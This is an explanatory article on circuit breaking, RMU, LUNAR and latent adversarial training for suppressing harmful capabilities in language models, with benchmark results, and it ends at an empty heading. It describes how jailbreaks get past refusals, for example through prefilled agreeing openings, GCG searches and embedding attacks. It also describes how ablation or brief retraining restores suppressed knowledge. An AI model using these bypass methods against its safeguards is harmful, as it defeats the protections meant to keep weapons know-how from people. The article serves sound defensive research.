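# Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training: how they suppress harmful capabilities and what they leave intact

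## Refusal, suppression and removal in a language model

Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training are two ways of fine-tuning a large language model so that it stops producing harmful content, such as help with building a weapon. Circuit breaking disrupts the internal representations from which the model would produce a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training trains the model to behave well while an adversary tampers with its internal state. The best-known versions of both date from 2024. Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts (jailbreaks) that get past the refusals. Both methods are meant to place the defence deeper in the model.

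Researchers disagree about whether methods such as circuit breaking and latent adversarial training remove a dangerous ability from a model or only make it harder to access. The answer depends on how a language model stores and uses what it has learned.

### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, each vector has 12,288 entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the current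 token's vector. A feed-forward block then computes something from that updated vector alone and adds its result too. With $x^{l}$ for a token's vector after layer $l$:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feedforward}^{l}$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. The model samples the next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

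The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called an activation, or internal representation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer deletes it. A late layer can therefore override an earlier result without erasing it. Because layers add to the stream, researchers can also look for a concept as a direction in its space of thousands of dimensions, for instance by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another.

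A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. They hold what the model has learned, and they stay fixed after training, whatever the prompt. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text, and they show only what the weights compute for that input.

### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Nobody can screen all the dangerous material out of a dataset that large. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset, usually with much smaller updates to the weights.

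Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a very common alternative that takes less compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. On GPT-3, the correction could have a rank of one or two, out of a possible 12,288, and the number of trained parameters could be as small as 0.01% of the full model. A developer can merge $BA$ into the weights for use and later subtract it to recover the original model exactly.

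A very small edit can change how a very large model behaves. This weakly suggests that fine-tuning may leave most of what the model learned in pretraining intact, though a small edit in the right place could still destroy a particular computation.

### Refusal as a check in front of a capability

Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests, each paired with a reply to imitate and often one to avoid. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which one part of the training loss pushes the model towards a refusal and another pushes it away from a harmful reply. Both parts score only the output text, so neither directly trains the model to lose the underlying knowledge, such as chemistry. The model can satisfy both by learning to detect harmful requests and refuse them, while the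 knowledge needed to answer them stays intact.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the activation direction that tracks whether a request is harmful differs from the one that produces a refusal. Pushing activations along the refusal direction tends to elicit refusals without changing the model's internal assessment of harm. *HARC* (2026) finds the widest gap between the two directions in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and suggests that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work tracing the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block), and other work in which a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards.

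Refusal can be shallow in the text as well as in the network. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), a study of Llama-2 and Gemma models, found that safety training had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a reply. If an attacker can get the model to begin by agreeing, the rest of the reply tends to comply too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming this holds for all aligned models, and newer training does affect later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of a reply from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. This is a real gain against attacks on the opening words, but it measures only the model's output and doesn't show what the weights contain.

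The usual response to jailbreaks is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them. This makes the model more robust to attacks like those found in the search, but it can still fail on other kinds of attack. Latent adversarial training follows the same procedure but attacks the model's activations instead of its input.

### The wrapper picture

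Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) named the check-in-front arrangement in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. To see what fine-tuning does to an existing ability, they built small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. One kind of model learned in pretraining to count how often certain letters occur in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, on data in which b often occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get the right answer on such strings by counting the b's, or by continuing to count the a's and adding one.

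Models that had seen little b-counting in pretraining took the shortcut. After fine-tuning with small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the a-counting. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the thin added part a wrapper around the original capability.

They then took small language models that write simple English stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and briefly retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, the two fine-tuned models with the lowest rate still put a twist in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model pretrained without any twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the rate was 56% and 44% in the fine-tuned models and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 81% in the fine-tuned models and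 44% in the control.

These are tiny models, and the results have exceptions. Larger training steps degraded the old counting ability when it was a poor fit for the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a wrapper, but a method that deliberately targets a capability might do better at removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this work as a reason to try latent adversarial training.

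Comparison with a control model also helps distinguish suppression from removal, two terms that researchers often blur. Suppression means the model no longer shows a capability under ordinary use, whether or not its weights still support it. Removal means the weights no longer support the capability, so restoring it takes about as much data as teaching it to a model that never had it. By that standard, Jain and colleagues suppressed the plot twists but did not remove them.

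### Machine unlearning

Removal already had its own research field, machine unlearning, which began with privacy. European data protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but a model trained on those data may still carry traces of them. The obvious fix is to delete the records and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. An early technique called SISA split the training data into shards so that a deletion required retraining only part of the system. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out that SISA doesn't help if a developer has already trained the model without splitting the data this way.

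The field's original standard still comes from the expensive remedy. Take a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$ inside it. Unlearning succeeds if the edited model is indistinguishable from one trained on $D$ without $F$. Training involves chance, so the formal version compares distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the approximate form as

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

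where $\Theta'$ is the edited model, $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, and $\tau$ the difference one is willing to tolerate. Researchers can choose the distance measure. They cannot drop the retrained model from the comparison and still call the result unlearning in this sense.

In practice, unlearning methods for language models minimise a sum of two losses, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes as $\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$. The forget loss applies to the forget set, and its simplest form reverses the usual training objective to make that text less likely. The retain loss penalises damage on a retain set, which is text the model should handle as before, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses.

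More recently, researchers have used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reasoned that even a successful jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model no longer had. For biology, the forget set might hold papers on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set general biology. To measure progress, they wrote WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the knowledge itself would spread it. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks what an attacker needs, but they do not take a high score as proof of danger, since the model may be unable to combine the facts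 into a working plan.

Researchers usually report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, to check that a method has not simply broken the model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the open model Zephyr-7B before and after RMU, an unlearning method from the WMDP paper that scrambles activations on hazardous text. The model's score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

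Those numbers are consistent with removal, but a WMDP score near chance evidently does not distinguish an unlearned model from one that has learned to refuse. Łucki and colleagues also put the same model through ordinary safety training, teaching it to refuse questions on the same topics, and its WMDP biology score fell to 27.9%. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal in words could not by itself explain the drop. The safety-trained model's MMLU score fell further than the unlearned model's, to 49.7%.

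Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability and should not be described with the word "unlearning". Someone has to make a policy decision about whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, because hazardous knowledge is not a definite list of training documents. Yoon and colleagues group RMU with circuit breaking as methods that obfuscate internal representations. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, likewise classify RMU by intention as suppression, though Li and colleagues presented it as removing knowledge.

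The objection to the vocabulary seems right, but the retraining standard is also an awkward fit for safety. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. A model retrained without the forget set could do the same, and it would still fully meet the retraining standard.

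### Output, activations and weights

Researchers can seldom afford to retrain a large model just for comparison, so they usually test the edited model directly. They use these tests to answer three different questions.

Anyone who can send the model a prompt can test whether it still produces harmful output, using ordinary prompts, jailbreaks or the WMDP benchmark.

Information may still be readable in a model's activations even when the model no longer outputs it. Testing for this requires access to the model's internals, typically to train a probe on them. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and found that with most of them, the supposedly forgotten information was still present in the intermediate layers, where they could steer the model into using it again.

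One way to check whether the weights still support the capability is a relearning test, which trains the model briefly and measures how fast the capability returns. Another is directional ablation, which deletes the component of the activations along one chosen direction. Ablation doesn't train the model, so if the capability comes back, the weights must already have supported it.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats refusal, suppression and removal roughly as successive levels, ranking behavioural suppression below weakened representations and both below true forgetting. Methods do not always fit this order. In the RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested, reading answers directly off the activations did little better than chance, yet the weights still supported most of the capability. Scrambled activations can hide a computation that a small change to the model would restore.

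The protection a model needs depends on how people can access it. If they can use it only through a company's interface and cannot fine-tune it, reliably suppressing harmful outputs may be enough. Once the weights are public, anyone with modest hardware can retrain the model, so its safety depends on which harmful capabilities remain in the weights.

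## How circuit breaking redirects internal representations

Circuit breaking scores the activations a model computes while it processes harmful text, whereas refusal training scores the text the model writes. It changes the weights so that those activations are no longer useful for continuing the harmful text. Methods of this kind differ mainly in where they move the activations. RMU, the unlearning method that Łucki and colleagues tested, moves them all toward one random point. Representation Rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaking method, only requires them to turn away from the direction they had in the original model. Both methods add a second loss that keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

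### RMU and its random target

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) grew out of an earlier method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues tested the parts of CUT separately and found that its effect came from making the activations longer, whatever direction they pointed in. RMU therefore still lengthens the activations but picks the direction at random.

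Training uses two copies of the model: a frozen original and a copy that learns. Let $h(t)$ be the frozen copy's activation for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h'(t)$ the learning copy's activation for the same token at the same layer. RMU draws a vector $u$ with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length one, and keeps it fixed throughout training. The forget loss is the average squared distance between the learning copy's activations and a long vector in the direction of $u$:

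$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \lVert h'(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2$$

Here $L_f$ is the number of tokens in a forget-set text, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the two copies' activations on a retain-set text with $L_r$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{retain} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \lVert h'(t) - h(t) \rVert_2^2$$

RMU minimises $\mathcal{L}_{forget} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$. The right settings vary a lot between models. Li and colleagues used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for Yi-34B. In both cases they trained only the feed-forward blocks in the chosen layer and the two layers before it, for at most 500 updates. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous biology and cybersecurity text suddenly grew much longer after about 200 updates, while those on harmless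 text in the same fields stayed close to their original length.

Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such long activations. A plausible reason is that transformer blocks rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. If one random component makes up nearly all of the vector's length, rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing.

The choice of retain set also matters. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a set of general Wikipedia articles, because texts too close to the forget set tended to reteach the model what RMU was suppressing. Wikitext made the suppression less precise, though, because it gives RMU little information about where hazardous biology ends. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what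 guessing would give, while its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

### Why the target's length and the layer matter

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what a model does once RMU has succeeded. They assume that every forget-set token now has the activation $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after the chosen one, and $W$ for the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. For small errors, the scores are approximately

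$$W g(cu) + W\,\nabla g(cu)^{\top}\epsilon$$

The first term is the same for every hazardous text, and the second is noise. The scores therefore contain almost no information about the input text, which would explain why RMU models give wrong or nonsensical answers on hazardous topics. To test this, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest token score at each of 30 steps of the answer. After RMU, those top scores were lower and varied less than in the original model.

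The same account helps explain a result that Li and colleagues had taken as a sign of robustness. They attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search that needs access to the weights and uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that will make it comply. GCG got the original model to answer two hazardous questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activation is close to $cu$ whatever the prompt, changing a token hardly changes the attacker's loss. The gradients are then close to zero and can't guide the search, so GCG would fail even if the knowledge were still in the weights.

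What about the length $c$? Dang and colleagues replace the later layers with a linear approximation, the matrix $J$, and derive a relation between $c$ and the average forget-set activation $\hat{h}$:

$$c = \frac{\lVert J(\hat{h} - \epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert Ju \rVert}\,\cos\big(Ju,\ J(\hat{h} - \epsilon)\big)$$

According to this formula, activations should align more closely with $u$ as $c$ increases. Measurements at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B are consistent with this, since most of the cosines between the activations and $u$ are close to 1 when $c$ is 5 or 10. Raising $c$ also lowers WMDP accuracy faster, but it reduces MMLU accuracy more.

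The derivation is rough and does not show which $c$ suits which layer, so Dang and colleagues investigated that experimentally. They added a fixed amount of noise to the activations at one layer and measured how much it disturbed the layers after it. The disturbance shrank with depth, which suggests that a deeper layer needs a longer target to do the same damage. They then ran RMU on Zephyr-7B with $c$ fixed at 6.5 and varied the target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10, where activations on the forget set start out shorter than 6.5 and grow towards that length during training. It mostly failed in layers 11 to 31, where they start out longer than 6.5. Their length barely changed during training, although the loss allows them to shrink, and the forget loss did not converge.

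The proposed remedy, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the original activation's length by replacing $c\,u$ with $\beta \lVert h(x) \rVert u$, so with $\beta = 5$ the target is always five times as long. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, WMDP accuracy was 15.6% lower than with RMU in biology and 9.6% lower in cybersecurity. At layer 7, where RMU already works, biology accuracy fell by less, from 28.8% to 23.7%, and MMLU accuracy, which should stay high, fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. Users still have to choose $\beta$ by trial, but no longer separately for each layer.

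*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as still one of the most widely used unlearning methods, but shows that it changes more than necessary. RMU collapses the activations for all hazardous text to a single point, although a model would lose the ability to continue the text if its activations merely stopped depending on the next token. The paper's own method, PINT, removes only that dependence.

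### Representation Rerouting

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop harmful output in general, whereas RMU had targeted knowledge of particular subjects. They argue that attackers can trick a model into writing, say, instructions for a weapon in countless ways, but that the model must represent the harmful content internally whichever trick they use. A defence that acts on that representation would not need to anticipate the attacks. The name "circuit breaker" comes from the electrical device that cuts the current during a fault. RR acts on the whole activation vector and does not locate a particular circuit in the network.

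Circuit breaking depends on the assumption that harmful content has much the same internal representation however the attacker obtains it. If a request disguised in a new way produces sufficiently different activations, circuit breaking may not redirect them.

Like RMU, RR uses a frozen original and a second copy that learns. The second copy learns only through LoRA corrections, which Zou and colleagues chose because they made training more stable and preserved more of the model's abilities. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, they put a correction on every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. Each training step goes as follows:

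1. Draw a batch of text from the forget set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, and another from the retain set.
2. Run both batches through both copies and record the activations at the target layers.
3. On the forget set, measure how closely the two copies' activations point in the same direction.
4. On the retain set, measure the distance between the two copies' activations.
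5. Add the two losses, with weights that depend on how far training has gone, and update the LoRA corrections.

Training took 150 steps with batches of 16, or about 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor.

The forget loss is the cosine of the angle between the original activation $h$ and the tuned activation $h'$, cut off at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{h' \cdot h}{\lVert h' \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}\right), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

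Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, and suppose the original activation on a piece of harmful text is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the tuned copy produces $(4, 3)$, also of length 5, the cosine is

$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3}{5 \times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

The loss is 0.96, because the activation has turned by only about 16 degrees. If the tuned copy instead produces $(4, -3)$, the top of the fraction is $12 - 12 = 0$, so the two activations are at right angles, or orthogonal, and the loss is zero.

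The cut-off matters for an activation such as $(-3, -4)$, which has a cosine of $-1$. Without it, training would go on rewarding the model past the right angle until the activation pointed exactly backwards. A backwards activation lies on the same line as the original, so it could carry the same information with the sign reversed. With the cut-off, the loss stops pushing once the activation is orthogonal. (Orthogonality shows that the activation has turned, which is weaker evidence than it may seem about whether the information has gone.)

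RR does not specify which new direction a representation should take. In two dimensions only one line is orthogonal to $(3, 4)$, but in a space of thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly orthogonal to a given one. Training can therefore move the representation to whichever of these directions is easiest to reach. The loss also ignores length, so it is zero for both $(4, -3)$ and $(40, -30)$.

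The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two activations, $\lVert h - h' \rVert_2$, so it depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If a harmless text had the original activation $(3, 4)$ and the tuned copy produced $(6, 8)$, the direction would be unchanged, but the retain loss would be 5. If the tuned copy produced $(4, -3)$ instead, the loss would be about 7.07.

### The coefficient schedule

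Zou and colleagues do not weight the two losses equally from the start. With $T$ training steps in total, the weights at step $t$ are

$$c_{forget} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_{retain} = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ is 10, so the forget weight starts at 10, falls to 7.5 after 75 steps, and ends at 5, while the retain weight rises from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5 over the same period. For Mistral-7B, $\alpha$ is 5, so both weights end at 2.5.

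The retain weight can start at zero because the LoRA corrections also start at zero, making the two copies of the model identical. At that point, every cosine on the forget set is 1 and every distance on the retain set is 0, so there is nothing to repair. Training first breaks the harmful activations, then puts increasing weight on repairing the damage this does elsewhere.

At the end of training, when the two losses have equal weights, a large disturbance of harmless text adds far more to the total loss than a failure to reroute harmful text. The forget loss cannot exceed 1, so with a weight of 5 it contributes at most 5. The retain loss has no upper limit, and with the same weight, the move from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ on harmless text would contribute about 35.

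### Harmful answers without their requests

To build the forget set, Zou and colleagues had a language model with no safety training generate short harmful requests in many categories, along with answers that complied. They discarded examples that closely resembled the ones in HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they planned to test on.

Pairing each harmful request with its harmful answer can cause problems if the model already refuses such requests. When Llama-3 reads a plainly harmful request, its activations partly reflect that it is about to refuse. If RR trained the model to move away from those activations, it could damage the refusals and still miss the state in which the model writes harmful content. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers. Reading a harmful answer alone puts the model in roughly the state it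 would be in after a successful jailbreak, which is the state RR is meant to disrupt. When an example does include a request, the loss covers the request's tokens as well as the answer's, which Zou and colleagues say makes the defence more robust.

The retain set contains ordinary conversations from UltraChat and prompts from XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusal. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues added examples of the model correctly refusing harmful requests. These examples preserve the model's existing refusals, so it can still politely decline a direct request, and the circuit breaker only needs to act when refusal fails. Mistral-7B had no refusal training to protect, so its data did not need these examples.

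With different training data, the same losses work on other kinds of harmful behaviour. For a version of Mistral that also accepts images, Zou and colleagues added harmful exchanges about pictures and applied the forget loss at layer 16 to every token after the image. For models that call software functions, they added harmful function calls to the forget set and ordinary ones to the retain set.

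### What the ablations found

To find out which parts of RR matter, Zou and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. They measured the average success rate of six kinds of attack and the score on MT-Bench, a test in which another language model grades the replies in a conversation. With the full version of RR, Llama-3-8B had an average attack success rate of 2.5% and an MT-Bench score of 8.0.

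Without the examples designed to get past refusal, the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 5.8%, while the MT-Bench score barely changed, at 8.1. Without refusals in the retain set, the attack success rate fell to 0.6%, but the MT-Bench score also dropped. One likely reason that these refusals reduce robustness is that they require the model to keep its original activations on some text about harmful subjects, which limits how widely the circuit breaker can act.

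How well each loss worked depended on the model. On Llama-3-8B, RMU's loss, the distance from one fixed random unit vector, failed to converge, as did a loss that used random vectors centred on zero. A loss that drew a new random vector with positive entries at every step converged and matched RR's MT-Bench score, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss converged and gave a lower attack success rate than RR (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5).

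The failure on Llama-3 may have occurred because a target of length one is probably shorter than the activations at layers 10 and 20. In their work on adaptive RMU, Dang and colleagues found that RMU's loss stalls when the target is shorter than the activations. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zou and colleagues targeted the same layers in Mistral. They also mention that a long fixed target can work but takes a lot of tuning. The main evidence for the cosine loss is therefore that it trains reliably on both models with little tuning and does less harm to their abilities, although it was not the most robust option on Mistral.

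Another experiment by Zou and colleagues bears on the assumption that harmful content has a common representation. They split the forget set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model on all six. Each Llama-3 model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection depended less on the category. Different kinds of harm seem to share only part of their representation, at least in Llama-3, so a developer can't expect a few examples of one kind to protect against the rest.

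Zou and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B at each token. They gave both versions the opening words of a harmful answer, as if the model had already begun to comply. At layer 5 the activations hardly differed. Starting at layer 10, the first layer with a loss on it, the cosine similarity between them changed sharply before the model had generated any words of its own. In a Mistral example with a disguised key word, the change came only after the model had started writing.

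The activations often became much longer too, although nothing in RR's loss rewards length. RMU is designed to lengthen activations, and the work on CUT found that length was what made it effective. RR may disrupt the later layers partly in the same way, with the right angle between the new and original activations explaining only part of the effect. The ablations don't separate the two effects, because none of them held the length fixed.

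Tripping the circuit breaker leaves such a visible trace that a developer could also train a probe to detect it and stop the model. Zou and colleagues tested a related idea on the unmodified models. They trained a probe on the same two datasets to check every token of a reply, and replaced the reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. This came fairly close to RR's robustness, although the attackers in that test did not know about the probe or try to evade it.

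### Circuit breaking as contrastive learning

Several later methods keep the two-part loss but change where the harmful activations are sent. A simple variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) adds a random vector to each original activation, so different texts keep different targets instead of collapsing to one point. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes disturbing only selected features, arguing that RMU and related methods disturb activations indiscriminately even though hazardous and harmless knowledge may share parts of the same space.

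Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, start from RR and show that its loss is a special case of a much older one. Contrastive learning trains a network to place similar inputs close together and dissimilar inputs far apart. A standard loss from 2006 pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until the distance $d$ between them reaches a margin $m$, with a penalty proportional to $\max(0, m - d)$. Take $d = 1 - \cos(h, h')$ as the distance and 1 as the margin, and the penalty becomes

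$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - (1 - \cos(h, h'))\big) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

which is RR's forget loss. The "dissimilar pair" is the same harmful text as processed by the original and tuned models.

Seen this way, RR leaves two things to chance. It compares each harmful activation only with its own former position, so nothing keeps the new harmful activations away from the harmless ones. Nor does anything gather the harmful activations in one place, where the model might respond to all of them in a uniform way. Simko and colleagues replace the loss with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. Let $h_h$ and $h'_h$ be the original and tuned activations on a harmful text, $h_b$ and $h'_b$ those on a benign one, and $\bar{h}'$ the average tuned activation over the harmful texts in a batch. The two main terms are

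$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h'_h, \bar{h}') - d(h'_h, h_h) + m_h\big)$$

$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h_b, h'_b) - d(h'_b, \bar{h}') + m_b\big)$$

The harmful term reaches zero when a harmful activation is closer to the average of the harmful group than to its old position by at least $m_h$. The benign term reaches zero when a benign activation is closer to its old position than to the harmful group by at least $m_b$. A third term keeps the tuned model's predictions on benign text close to the original model's.

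The margins, like RR's cut-off at zero, limit how far the loss can fall. RepBend, another successor to RR, has no such limit because it pushes harmful activations away by straight-line distance, which can grow indefinitely. Simko and colleagues describe it as hard to train because its loss can fall forever.

Simko and colleagues also change how they obtain harmful activations for training. Safety-trained models refuse most plain requests, which is why Zou and colleagues left the requests out. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small attack module at a randomly chosen layer and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. They then train the defence on the resulting activations. They retrain the module periodically as the model learns to resist it, which makes the method similar to latent adversarial training. This also makes training much slower than RR, taking up to 12 hours on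 one H200 processor for Llama-3-8B.

The clearest gains came against embedding attacks, in which an attacker with access to the weights optimises the model's input vectors directly instead of searching for words. Using the best of six attack settings for each of 41 harmful requests, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 29% for RR, 12% for the triplet loss and 5% for the triplet loss with the attack module, as measured by StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores how harmful a reply is. HarmBench's classifier gave 90%, 66% and 76% for the same attacks. Simko and colleagues think it tends to score a reply on its opening words, even when the rest is incoherent. The triplet loss did better than RR on both classifiers, but their results lead to different conclusions about whether the attack module helps and whether any of these models is safe against an attacker who has the weights.

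In an ablation with both additions removed, the triplet loss performed about as well as RR, as the mathematics would suggest. Grouping the harmful activations together consistently improved results. Also separating them from the benign activations made little difference overall. It helped against prompt attacks, but the version without it did better against embedding attacks.

Simko and colleagues also tested whether each defence carries over to harmful text in a different form. They took 159 harmful requests and answers, randomly changed the capitalisation or translated them into other languages, and measured how far the defence moved the activations on each altered version relative to the original. A ratio of 1 would mean that it moved both equally far. For the altered version that moved least, the average ratio was 0.63 with RR and 0.80 with the full triplet loss, measured by straight-line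 distance. RR's effect therefore extends to forms of text it was not trained on but is noticeably weaker there, which qualifies the claim that the defence doesn't depend on the form of the attack.

### LUNAR and the state of not knowing

RMU and RR both tend to leave a model incoherent on the text they target. Zou and colleagues suggested that a later method might instead send harmful activations somewhere meaningful, such as a direction associated with refusal. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar to unlearn facts, moving activations on the forget set towards the region where activations lie when the model says it cannot answer.

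To find that region, they collect reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These can be harmful requests, if the model has had safety training, or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. The redirection vector is the difference between two averages, taken at one layer of the original model:

$$r = \text{mean activation on reference prompts} - \text{mean activation on the forget set}$$

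Training moves each forget-set activation $a(x)$ towards $a(x) + r$ and penalises any movement on the retain set. *TULIP* (2026) gives a slightly more general target, $a(x) + c\,r$, where $c$ controls how far the activations move.

LUNAR applies this redirection to the output of a single feed-forward block and trains only the block's last matrix. The output depends linearly on that matrix, so finding the best values is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, although approximating it by gradient descent takes less compute for large models. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by trying out the redirection and comparing the replies with two sets of sentences. They want replies that resemble admissions of not having the information, not refusals on grounds of danger or ethics.

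LUNAR moves every forget-set activation by the same vector, so the differences between activations survive. This is probably why the model can still refer to the particular question it is declining. In one test, Shen and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B the details of contracts between invented companies, then used LUNAR to suppress those details. Asked when one contract took effect, the model replied that it could not determine the date, and it named both companies correctly. A model retrained without the contract made up a date. The LUNAR model's answer is more useful, but it departs from the standard that an unlearned model should behave like one retrained without the data.

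Shen and colleagues score methods by how far they fall from an ideal where the model reproduces none of the forget set and all of the retain set. On the contract data, LUNAR's score was between 2.9 and 11.7 times better than those of earlier methods, depending on the model. They also report that LUNAR withstands several attacks by an attacker with access to the weights. Their tests used invented contracts, invented authors and common facts with one short answer, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, but no hazardous knowledge. Dangerous expertise is spread over many related facts and skills, and a single vector computed from an average may not redirect all of them equally well.

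## What a circuit-broken model does with harmful requests

A circuit-broken model complies with far fewer harmful requests than the original, at least when the whole request arrives in one message. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench, which pairs harmful requests with a range of attacks. RR reduced Mistral-7B's average rate of harmful answers from 76.7% to 9.8%. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused most plain requests, the average fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

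A circuit-broken model often refuses harmful requests, although the name "circuit breaker" suggests that it would start to write something harmful and then break off. This has led to a dispute over whether RR disables harmful output or mainly teaches the model to recognise it.

### The HarmBench results

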